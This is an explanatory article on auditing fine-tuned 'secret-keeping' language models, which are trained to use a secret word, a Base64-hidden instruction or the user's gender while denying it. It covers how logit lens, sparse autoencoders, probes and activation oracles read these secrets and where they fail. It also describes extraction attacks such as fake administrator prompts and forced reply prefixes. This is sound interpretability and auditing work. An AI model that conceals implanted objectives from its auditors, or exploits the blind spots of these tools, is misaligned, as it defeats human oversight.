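# How language models store secrets and hidden objectives implanted by fine-tuning

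## What does it mean to say that a fine-tuned model stores a secret linearly?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a new skill or style. Safety researchers also use it to give a model a known fault or secret, so that they can test detection methods on it. They call such a model a *model organism*. One kind is the *secret-keeping model*, which uses a piece of information but denies having it when asked.

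The simplest case is a word-guessing game called Taboo, which comes from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). In a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to play the game with the secret word "gold". In the training conversations, the assistant hints at the word (Olympic victories, wedding rings) but declines when a user orders it to say the word. The word appears in neither the training conversations nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

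To keep producing hints that fit gold, the trained model must represent the word in some form in its internal numbers. A weighted sum of those numbers might be enough to detect the word, or detecting it might require a curved or multi-step rule. The difference matters to an *auditor*, a person or model trying to find out what the training implanted, because most of the available tools compute weighted sums.

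### Activations, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer in turn computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each token, known as the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by an output matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

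Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers that turn one activation into the next. Cywiński and colleagues used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix. "Low-rank" means that the added matrix depends on only a few directions in its input and produces output along only a few directions, 16 of each in the guessing-game models.

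A secret is stored permanently in the weights and appears in the activations when the model processes text that requires it. Nearly all the tools discussed here read activations, so "stored linearly" describes the form the secret takes in them.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A *linear probe* has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(w^\top h + b)$$

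where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ turns the resulting score into an answer, for example by a threshold. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far $h$ extends along it. Information is *linearly decodable* if such a weighted sum and threshold recovers it.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make the definition exact. Fix a model, a layer $l$, a distribution of inputs $D$ and a feature $y(x)$ to read from each input $x$. The feature is linearly represented there if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

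$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell\left(W h^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of a single reading and $\varepsilon$ is the average error one is willing to tolerate. Change the model, the layer, the inputs or the feature and the answer can change too. Lee and colleagues recall a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes asked to tell black pieces from white ones got only 62 to 75 per cent right. Probes asked to tell "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99 per cent. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported a nonlinear representation of the board.

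Papers often report a probe's results as an *AUC*, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A *nonlinear probe* is a small neural network or a quadratic classifier, again trained on activations with known labels. It can read a *nonlinear code*, a way of storing information that a curved or multi-step rule can separate but no single weighted sum can. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) took two hidden values, each +1 or −1, mixed them into 64 numbers with a random affine map, and trained probes to detect whether the two values were equal. The linear probe's balanced accuracy was 0.501, about chance, while the quadratic probe's was 1.000. The linear probe failed because equality depends on the product of the two values, which a weighted sum cannot compute.

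A quadratic probe's extra power makes its success harder to interpret. On 64 numbers, a linear probe has 65 coefficients to fit and a full quadratic probe has 2,145. A flexible enough probe can learn to do the task itself, and its success is then weak evidence about the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that can be computed from the input. One standard safeguard is to train the same probe on scrambled labels and see how well it does. With a fine-tuned model, a second safeguard is to train the same probe on the original model's activations.

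### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, and an auditor who does not know the secret has none. Two widely used tools work without them.

The *logit lens* applies the model's output matrix to a middle-layer activation to see which words it points to:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling the model performs before its final step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The score for the word "gold" is the weighted sum $u_{\text{gold}}^\top\, \mathrm{norm}(h)$, where $u_{\text{gold}}$ is that word's row of the matrix. Apart from the rescaling, the logit lens is a set of ready-made linear readouts, one for each token in the vocabulary. Middle layers may not use the same coordinates as the last one, so a variant called the tuned lens adds a learned linear correction for each layer.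 *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes both versions.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents, many of them interpretable. In its usual form the strength of latent $i$ is

$$a_i = \sigma(e_i^\top h + c_i), \qquad h \approx d_0 + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $\sigma$ sets small and negative values to zero, $e_i$ is the direction along which the latent reads the activation, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training pushes most of the $a_i$ to zero on any given token. People then label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. As Rumbelow (2026) observes in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, this design commits the user in advance to the view that each feature is a direction and that every activation is a sum of a few of them. The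 SAEs that Cywiński and colleagues used came from the original models, before fine-tuning. They could show a secret only through latents that already existed for some related concept.

### Four claims about a secret

"The secret is in the activations" can mean four things, each of which needs different evidence: the information is present, a trained linear probe recovers it, an off-the-shelf tool displays it, or the model uses it.

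Presence is the weakest claim, requiring only that some decoder, however complicated, could recover the information. Cywiński and colleagues argue that a model must represent its secret internally in order to act on it. This is hard to dispute when the model is composing a hint about its secret word, "gold". The argument applies less well when a user simply demands the word, because the model can refuse without using the secret. Presence is also hard to disprove. *Excess Separability* points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place where the researcher looked.

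When a trained linear probe succeeds, it shows that the information is linearly decodable at that layer for those inputs, but not that the activations are organised around it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) passed two hidden variables through a random, untrained network and found that a linear readout recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Even in much wider random networks, the two variables explained only about a fifth of the variation in the activations. In a network trained to make them readable, with a penalty on large weights, that share rose to 99 per cent. The paper studies simulations and vision models, but the same caution applies to language models, because a rich enough set of features makes many things linearly readable whether or not training put them there. This is one more reason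 to run the same probe on a secret-keeping model and on the original model before fine-tuning.

Finding a secret with an off-the-shelf tool is in one respect better evidence than finding it with a trained probe. The logit lens's directions, for example, were fixed before anyone looked for the secret, so they cannot have been fitted to labels for it. But an off-the-shelf tool can only reveal a secret that lies along a direction it contains. If a secret is stored along a direction that matches no vocabulary word and no SAE latent, these tools will miss it, although a probe trained with labels would find it. A blank result from the logit lens is therefore poor evidence of nonlinear storage.

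Reading information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Activations can hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later computation uses. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation and observe the effect on the output. They may remove a direction, add a multiple of it (*steering*), or replace the activation with one from a different input (*patching*).

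Information that a probe can read from a model may matter little to the model's output, and this is clearest in a small model whose task is fully known. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read from the residual stream how many brackets were open, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probes found did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Accuracy depended far more on attention, the mechanism that lets the computation at one token draw on another. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. Further tests showed, however, that the directions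 the probes found do play some part in computing where the attention goes.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but patching those activations flipped the model's answer.

Steering results need more careful interpretation than removal results. Lee and colleagues cite an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning it up made the model write about the bridge, although the model had no secret about bridges. Similarly, if adding a "gold" direction makes a guessing-game model talk about gold, this shows only that the direction can influence the output. If removing the direction makes the model's hints worse, this shows that the model had been relying on it.

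### Secrets that stay fixed and secrets that change with the prompt

Ordinary probing requires a feature that varies across inputs. To find a direction for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from happy and unhappy texts and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The "gold" model provides no such contrast, because its secret is "gold" on every input. A classifier could therefore be right every time by always answering "gold", without using the activations at all.

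Under the formal definition, if $y(x)$ is constant, the secret counts as linearly represented in every layer of the model, and even in a vector of random numbers, because $W = 0$ with $b$ set to that constant gives zero error. AUC is undefined because there are no negative examples. Calling a fixed secret "linearly stored" is therefore meaningful only if one specifies a comparison beyond different inputs to the same model.

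One way to get a comparison is to use directions that are already known. The logit lens compares "gold" with every other word in the vocabulary, so it compares words instead of inputs. A researcher can also learn a direction from ordinary text in which the concept varies, such as messages from users who state their gender, and then apply it to the fine-tuned model.

Another option is to compare many models, each with its own secret, and label each model by its secret. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, did this for the subject matter of training data. Rane made 36 LoRA fine-tunes of one small model from 18 datasets in five domains, such as medicine and computer code, and fitted a logistic regression, a kind of linear classifier, to predict the domain from a model's activations. The classifier was right 61 per cent of the time on models whose dataset it had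 never seen, against 20 per cent for guessing.

The study also shows why this approach is difficult. Each model is a single labelled example, so there are only 36 however many tokens one records. When Rane resampled whole datasets, the 95 per cent interval ran from about 42 to 81 per cent. The classifier was linear, but its inputs were summaries such as the length and spread of each layer's average activation, which are not weighted sums of coordinates. The result is therefore better evidence that the information is present than that it is linearly decodable. In a separate test, the same features identified the exact training dataset for all 36 models. A probe meant to tell "gold" models from "moon" models could likewise succeed by detecting an accidental feature of the training files. Guarding against that would take several models per word, each trained on independently written conversations.

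The third comparison is with the original model. The *activation difference* is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's activation on the same text:

$$\delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's cancels what the two models share. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) averaged this difference, $\delta$, over 10,000 ordinary texts at each of the first five token positions, then applied the logit lens and similar tools to the average. The method requires a copy of the original model. It also picks up everything that fine-tuning changed, so a habit of playing guessing games can appear in $\delta$ alongside the secret word.

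These difficulties don't arise when the secret arrives with the prompt. Cywiński and colleagues also trained a model to follow an instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, while refusing to reveal what the instruction says. One prompt might tell the model to answer as a telegram, and another to answer in Polish. Each prompt can be labeled with its instruction, so a researcher can train a probe on some prompts and test it on others. But because the encoded string is in the prompt, a flexible enough probe could decode it itself, and the researcher could mistakenly attribute the decoding to the model.

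The third model treats every user as a woman, or in a second version as a man, and denies knowing the user's gender. Training fixes this gender just as it fixes the word "gold", so the secret doesn't depend on who the user is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, but others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in particular contexts. A probe could learn to separate prompts that trigger the loyalty from prompts that do not. It would then detect that the behaviour is active, but the auditor would still have to find out to whom the model is loyal.

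| Implanted secret | Within one model | Available comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Fixed | Directions for other words; models with other words; the original model |
| User's gender | Fixed | Gender directions learned from ordinary text; the model trained on the other gender; the original model |
| Encoded instruction | Changes with the prompt | Prompts carrying different instructions |
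| Concealed objective | Objective fixed; the behaviour may depend on the prompt | Models with other objectives; the original model; for the trigger only, prompts with and without the behaviour |

### Why the form matters to an auditor

Auditors divide their tools into *black-box* tools, which use only inputs and outputs, and *white-box* tools, which also read or change activations. AuditBench's white-box tools are steering vectors, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. A steering vector is a direction, which AuditBench computes as the difference in activations between contrasting prompts. SAEs and the logit lens measure activations along directions. If a secret has no direction of its own, all of these tools can miss it even though the model still uses it.

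*Activation oracles*, the exception in that set, are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, which researchers insert at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). An oracle is a deep network, so in principle it can apply a curved or multi-step rule. What it can read in practice depends on its training, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations from word-guessing models can leave an oracle unable to read specific concepts.

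Researchers also rely on directions well beyond auditing. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the work invoking the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions, uses it as a working assumption to justify linear tools. Results from these tools are still valid as observations about particular models, but a nonlinear tool might have recovered more information in cases where nobody has tried one.

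## Could a secret word be read from the model's activations?

The secret word could often be read from the model's activations. In May 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, each with its own secret word, and tried to read the words with the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). With five guesses for each of ten replies, they found the word in 15 of the 20 models using the logit lens and in 11 using the SAE.

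Two features of the study weaken that result. The SAE score depended on a list the researchers had made from the answers. Both tools were also applied to activations recorded while the model was writing hints, and another model can guess most of the words from the hints alone. Later work on Taboo models avoided both problems and still recovered many of the words.

### How the models learned their words

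Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable Google model, wrote the training conversations. Each ran for three to five turns, in which a user asked for hints or guessed wrongly. Gemini's instructions rotated through 11 kinds of hint, including etymology, riddles and descriptions of what the thing is not. In one conversation for "dance", the assistant describes something people do with their feet, rejects the guess "jump" and later mentions what happens on the floor at a wedding. The researchers checked that no conversation contained the secret word or a variant such as its plural.

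They then fine-tuned one model per word with QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that compresses the fixed original weights to save memory. They used rank-8 adapters and trained for up to ten passes through the data. Every secret was a common English word that Gemma represents as a single token, such as "smile", "salt" or "moon".

Cywiński and colleagues use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for learning an unstated word from hints. The word "smile" never appears in the training data, so training penalized any probability the model gave to that token, because the correct next token was always something else. If a direction for "smile" is active in the trained model, the most likely reason is that it helps the model write hints about smiling.

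### Reading layer 32 with the logit lens

For each model, the researchers collected replies to ten prompts, all close paraphrases of "Give me a hint!". They took the activation at layer 32, out of 42, for every token of a reply and applied the logit lens to it. This gave each token $v$ in the vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$ at each position $t$. They averaged these over the $T$ positions in the reply:

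$$s(v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(v)$$

Next they removed every token that the model had written, since a model trained to avoid its secret word would not have written it. The tool's single guess was the remaining token with the highest score, and its five guesses were the top five.

The researchers chose layer 32 because the known secret words often appeared there. In the "smile" model, the secret word's probability peaked between about layers 30 and 37. The peaks tended to fall on tokens such as "a", "the" or an apostrophe, where a noun could plausibly come next. One possible explanation is that the middle layers predict the secret word as the next word and the later layers replace it with something permitted.

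### Reading layer 32 with a sparse autoencoder

The SAE came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection trained mainly on the original pre-trained Gemma 2 models. It was for layer 32 and had about 16,000 latents. Cywiński and colleagues averaged each latent's strength over the reply and kept the strongest one or five.

The researchers then matched latents to words by hand. For each of the 20 secret words, they chose the latent that corresponded to it most closely, such as latent 9936 for "smile". For "dance", they found two strong candidates and accepted either. Any latent outside these 21 counted as a wrong answer.

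Making this list required knowing the secrets. An auditor without that knowledge would see five numbered latents and have to interpret each one. The SAE scores therefore measure how often the right latent ranked near the top, an easier task than naming the word. The logit lens needed no such list, although the choice of layer did use the secret words.

An auditor can use ready-made descriptions of an SAE's latents to find the secret word, without a list made from the answers. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave the descriptions of the 20 top-ranked latents to a small language model that did not know the secret and asked it for one word. Across the 20 publicly released Taboo models, which cover the same words, its guess was correct or closely related 51 per cent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with those from May 2025, because the study used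 a larger SAE and accepted answers such as "music" for "song".

### How the tools compared with simply asking

Cywiński and colleagues compared the two tools with several black-box methods. They mainly measured the share of models for which at least one of ten attempts named the word, reasoning that an auditor can check a short list of candidates by hand.

| Method | At least one of ten attempts correct | Most frequent guess correct | All attempts correct |
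|---|---|---|---|
| Asking plainly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, before play | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, after three rounds | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 20% | 35% |
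| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 10% | 35% |

In the five-guess rows, a model counts as a success in the first column if at least one of up to 50 candidate words is correct. The results are still far better than chance, since Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Even the logit lens's 16.5 per cent with a single guess is strong evidence that the word's direction was active in those replies.

With five guesses, each tool found the word in 35 per cent of replies, but the logit lens found it at least once for 15 of the models and the SAE for 11. The SAE seems to have worked fairly consistently on some words and not at all on others. Neither tool could reliably single out the secret, since the most frequent guess was right for at most a quarter of the models. One likely reason is that very general latents and words recur from reply to reply. The researchers suggested filtering out latents that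 are active on too much text.

Two black-box methods did better. In one, the researchers played three rounds, asked for the word and then began the model's answer for it with a phrase such as "My secret word is". The model completed the phrase correctly at least once in 14 of the 20 cases. Without the earlier rounds, the same trick worked in only three. In the other, a separate language model read one hint at a time and guessed. It found 19 of the 20 words. (The main text names the guesser as Gemma 3 12B and the appendix as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a considerably stronger model.)

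The game therefore gave auditors no reason to look inside the model. It is still useful for studying how the word is stored in the activations, which a correct guess from the hints doesn't show.

### Was the word there before the hints?

The guesser's success also casts doubt on the activation readings. One hint from the "smile" model describes "a curve that can set things straight". Any capable model might represent "smile" while processing that sentence, even if it had no secret to keep. Running the original model on the same replies would show whether the word appears in its activations too. The May study did not include this check, but Cywiński and colleagues added one in October 2025 and found that readings from the original model did not help an auditor.

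For each of 21 Taboo models, Rumbelow took 500 game transcripts and recorded the layer-32 activation at the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, before the hint begins. Rumbelow also ran the original model on the same transcripts, then grouped nearby activations and kept only the groups that contained activations from the Taboo model and none from the original. Any trace of earlier hints should have appeared in both models, so these groups reflect what fine-tuning added.

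Rumbelow labeled each group by averaging its activations and ranking every vocabulary token by how closely the token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) pointed in the same direction as that average. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so this is close to a logit-lens reading. In 17 of the 21 models, some group had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those models the word ranked first. For "book" and "song", the best groups gave related words such as "novels" and "musicians". For "rock" and "salt", Rumbelow found no readable group at any of the seven layers tried.

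Picking the best group for each model required knowing the secret word. When Rumbelow looked only at the two groups that fine-tuning had enlarged most, the secret was among the top four tokens in 13 models. The results also depended heavily on the layer. In the "gold" model, the secret ranked first or second at layers 28, 32 and 36, but about 89,000th at layer 40. That fits the idea that the last layers suppress a word the middle layers represent.

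Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the hints. They gave each model a prompt such as "Hint me" and read a single activation at the start of the reply, before the user or the model had written anything about the word. Their own tool compares this activation with a database of 26 million activations, collected by running Gemma without Taboo training on about 3,900 ordinary documents. A language model then reads the ten closest matches, each with its surrounding text, and names their common theme. Its answer was correct or closely related to the secret word 73 per cent of the time. An activation oracle reached 80 per cent on the same task.

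The lookup gives evidence about the form in which the secret word is stored, because it measures closeness by inner products, which are weighted sums. It can succeed only if the activation of a Taboo model about to give a hint points in much the same direction as the original model's activations on ordinary text about the word.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides further evidence that the word is present early. It used a tool that describes activations in written explanations, and covered twelve Taboo models, built from three words and four underlying models. For one underlying model, the explanations named the secret at 21 per cent of positions in the user's message and 15 per cent in the reply. For another, only one explanation in 5,531 named a word belonging to a different Taboo model. Like an activation oracle, the tool could apply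 a nonlinear rule, so these results are better evidence that the word is present than that it is stored linearly.

### What form the word takes

When the output-matrix row for "smile" or latent 9936 identifies the secret, the fine-tuned model must be encoding part of it along a direction the original model already used for that word. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to activate its existing concept of a smile whenever it plays the game, rather than create a new representation for the secret.

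The evidence supports saying "part of" but nothing stronger. A high score along the "smile" direction does not show how much information about the secret lies in the activation's other directions. Cywiński and colleagues also did not remove the "smile" direction to see whether the hints got worse, so they did not establish that the model relies on it.

They also trained no probes, so they never compared a linear reader with a nonlinear one on the same activations. The closest comparison is between the activation oracle's 80 per cent and the lookup's 73 per cent, but the two tools differ in too many other ways for the seven-point gap to show whether some of the secret is stored nonlinearly. The training recipe also complicates the result, because narrow training data can make a secret unusually easy to read.

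Single-token secrets favoured the logit lens in particular, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge. For later work, they proposed multi-token secrets, abstract concepts and hidden objectives.

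## Could a hidden instruction or a user's gender be read in the same way?

Similar tools partly recovered hidden instructions and identified the user's gender most of the time, but no single tool worked well on every secret. In their October 2025 paper, Cywiński and colleagues gave a small language model the tools' readings of a larger model's activations and asked it to guess the larger model's secret. With the best tool for each task, the small model correctly guessed the secret word in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent from the hints alone, and the user's gender in 85 per cent, compared with 52 per cent without help.

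Those figures come from ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint. When the user demanded the secret outright, the tools almost never found the word, but they still found the instruction and the gender.

### How each model acquired its secret

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the secret word and the user's gender, but gave the hidden instruction in the prompt. They trained the secret-word models on "gold", "moon" and "flag", using 300 conversations with hints and 150 with refusals for each.

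The gender models learned from 500 questions that users ask about themselves. One question is how much iron the user should eat each day. In the data for the female version, the answer is the 18 mg recommended for most women under 50, and in the data for the male version it is 8 mg. The user never states a gender, so the model has to infer the one that fits all the answers. Another 150 examples trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. After this training the model often confused "my gender" with "your gender", so the researchers added 75 examples in which it explains that, as an AI, it has no gender.

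Following an encoded instruction requires a model that can decode Base64, so the researchers used Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B for this task. They trained it on about 43,000 examples that paired an ordinary question with an encoded instruction about language, structure or style. In one example, the hidden instruction is to write a telegram, and the answer about the history of smartphones has "STOP" between its sentences. They used another 5,000 examples to teach the model not to reveal the instruction.

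The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The paper's first version had left this chat out for the word and gender models, which made their secrets unrealistically easy to read.

Before trying any tools, the researchers checked that each model had learned its secret. They told the word models to think of any word and write an obvious hint for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated how clearly the hints pointed to the trained word. The instruction model had to follow 20 encoded instructions that were not in its training data. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. All the trained models did much better than the original models, and about as well as an original model with the secret written in its prompt. So if a tool finds nothing in one of these models, it isn't because the model failed to learn the secret.

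### How the guessing test worked

In each trial, the auditor received one prompt, one reply, the output of one tool and a description of the kind of secret to look for. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was the auditor for the word and the gender, and had one guess. For the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B had five guesses, and GPT-4 rated how close the best guess was in meaning. The researchers chose this smaller Llama because it cannot decode Base64.

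Besides the logit lens and SAEs, they used embedding similarity, which ranks vocabulary tokens by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as an activation. Apart from rescaling, this too is a linear readout. The SAE results were either written descriptions of the strongest latents or lists of the words whose embeddings were closest to those latents' directions.

To choose the strongest latents, the researchers used a score that favours rare ones:

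$$s = m \log \frac{1}{q}$$

Here $m$ is the latent's average strength over the token positions they read, and $q$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which it is active. Suppose a latent for punctuation has an average strength of 20 and is active on one token in ten. With natural logarithms, its score is 20 × 2.30, or about 46. A latent for gold with an average strength of 8, active on one token in a thousand, scores 8 × 6.91, or about 55, so it ranks higher even though it is less than half as strong.

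For the word models, the researchers read the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. For the gender models, they read first-person pronouns in the user's message, and for the instruction model, they read the Base64 string. All of these come before the reply. This avoided a weakness of the May 2025 study, whose readings could pick up hints that the model had just written.

The small auditors struggled with long lists, so the researchers broke some tasks into steps. For gender, the auditor first went through 200 latent descriptions and kept only those about gender. For the instruction, it guessed possible words at each position, dropped any related to the visible conversation, and assembled short instructions from the rest. The scores therefore depend on both the readings and the auditor's ability to sort through them.

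### Results on ordinary requests

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the word and gender models, and the average similarity rating out of 100 for the instruction. The figures in brackets come from a control in which the researchers took the readings from the original model instead.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
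| Also logit-lens words | 84.0 (19.4) | 18.5 (13.3) | 68.2 (51.5) |
| Also words with similar embeddings | 85.1 (29.9) | 48.8 (27.4) | 55.7 (49.3) |
| Also SAE descriptions | 62.4 (19.0) | 19.9 (6.0) | 85.4 (50.0) |
| Also SAE words | 84.7 (8.9) | 35.0 (14.2) | 57.6 (42.4) |

The control shows that the useful signal came from fine-tuning. If the request alone had been enough to reveal the secret, readings from the original model would have helped too. Instead, they made the auditor considerably worse at guessing the secret word, probably because its prompt told it to rely on the listed words when unsure, and the original model's words were irrelevant.

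In one example from the "gold" model, "gold" came first in the logit-lens list, which also included its translations into several languages and related words such as "bullion" and "medal". The model seems to represent the concept of gold, not just one English token.

For the hidden instruction, embedding similarity worked best and the logit lens made the auditor's guesses worse. A likely reason is that the logit lens shows what the model predicts next, which is usually more Base64 in the middle of a Base64 string. Embedding similarity can show what the model has just decoded. In one trial, the encoded instruction was "demonstrate firm resolve". As the model processed the string, the closest words changed from "Demon" to "demonstrate", and "firm" and "resolve" appeared later. Many words about pizza, the subject of the user's question, appeared in between.

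In that example, each decoded word lay along a direction the model already used for that word, at about the point where the word's encoding ended. This is good evidence that the individual words are stored linearly, but weaker evidence about the instruction as a whole, because the auditor had to pick out the words and put them together. The original Llama could also decode a little Base64, so its readings raised the score slightly, from 23.7 to 27.4.

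The gender result is more surprising because the test questions, on topics such as desk posture and eye strain, gave the model little reason to use the secret. The auditor could guess the user's gender no better than chance from the replies alone. But SAE latents about women's experiences or men's health were active on words like "I" and "my", which suggests that the model represents the user's gender even when the answer barely depends on it. As with the secret word, at least part of this secret lies along directions that existed before fine-tuning.

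Because the secret is fixed within each version of the model, testing both a female and a male version helped show whether a tool detected the user's gender or just favored one answer. A tool that always pointed to women would be right every time on the female version and wrong every time on the male version. Embedding similarity had some of this bias. It did about as well as the logit lens on the female version, but on the male version it often ranked words for women above words for men, so testing only the female version would have made it look better than it was.

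Cywiński and colleagues conclude that lists of words are more useful than SAE descriptions for all three kinds of secret, but in their gender results the descriptions scored higher, at 85.4 per cent against 57.6 for SAE words. Embedding similarity scored highest on the secret word and the hidden instruction but lowest of the four tools on gender, so an auditor who did not know the answer would have had to decide which tool to trust.

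### Results when the user demanded the secret

A second set of prompts was meant to make the models reveal the secret. Some imitated debugging messages or claimed administrator access, and others asked, "Based on our conversation, what is my gender?" The models usually refused, which gave the auditor no clue to the secret.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
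|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also logit-lens words | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Also words with similar embeddings | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Also SAE descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Also SAE words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |

For the secret word, the logit lens's success rate fell from 84 per cent to 4. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal the word without recalling it, because it only has to recognise what the user is asking for. The information is still in the weights, but in many of these conversations the activations may contain nothing for a tool to read.

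The other two columns fit this explanation. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, so the model may decode it while reading, whatever it then answers. A demand to decode the string may even encourage this, and readings from those demands contained fewer stray words from the conversation than readings from ordinary requests. A question about the user's gender likewise gives the model a reason to represent that gender.

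The researchers ran the original-model control only on ordinary requests. This leaves a gap in the test of the hidden instruction, because the original Llama might also decode a Base64 string when a user tells it to. The gap matters less for gender, because a tool that merely reacted to the word "gender" in the question would give the same answer for the female and male versions and be right half the time.

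Forcing the start of the model's reply raised the score above 90 for both the instruction and the gender, beating every tool that read activations. On the models hiding a secret word, the method mostly failed in English but worked much better when the user also asked for the word in another language. The researchers suspect that training suppressed the English token but left the concept intact.

### How activation oracles did on the same models

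Activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, met these demands better than the other tools. *Activation Oracles* trained them on about a million examples from the original models and none from a secret-keeping model. The examples included questions about the model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation.

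The researchers then ran the secret-keeping models on the demands, passed the resulting activations to an oracle and asked it a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

| Secret | Best earlier white-box tool | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 4% | 21% |
| Hidden instruction | 52% | 59% |
| User's gender | 87% | 97% |

For gender, the oracle's score rose to 99.5 per cent when it read only the last ten tokens of the prompt. For the secret word, reading the single token that opens the assistant's turn worked better than reading the whole prompt. The comparison on the secret word is uneven because the oracle study used 20 words and the earlier one used three. Still, an oracle that always gave the same answer could be right for only 5 per cent of the models, so its score of 21 per cent suggests that it was picking up some information about the word.

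An oracle's success does not show that a secret is stored linearly. The researchers insert each activation $v$ into the oracle's own residual stream $h$ near the start of the network:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This step keeps the activation's direction but rescales it to the length of the oracle's own activation. The oracle's remaining layers can process the result nonlinearly, so its answer does not show whether the information was encoded linearly.

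An oracle might even infer something that the model it reads never did. The researchers' summary of *Activation Oracles* gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could read those facts and make that inference.

The hidden instruction is especially open to this problem. Its oracle was built from Llama 3.3 70B, which can already decode some Base64, and received activations from the encoded string, so it might have reconstructed the string and decoded it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that this shortcut is realistic. In that study, a system reconstructed the input text from the activations and then answered questions using only the reconstruction. About half the time on one set of tasks, it matched tools that read the activations directly.

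The secret word is nowhere in the prompt, so reconstructing the text could not reveal it. The gap between 21 and 4 per cent could therefore mean that some of the information was in a form the linear tools could not read, but there are simpler explanations. The oracle read activations from halfway through the network, while the earlier tools read them from about three-quarters of the way through, where the oracle also did worse. The earlier method also relied on a small auditor to choose one word from a list of 100. Neither study trained a linear probe and a nonlinear probe on the same activations, which would be a fairer test.

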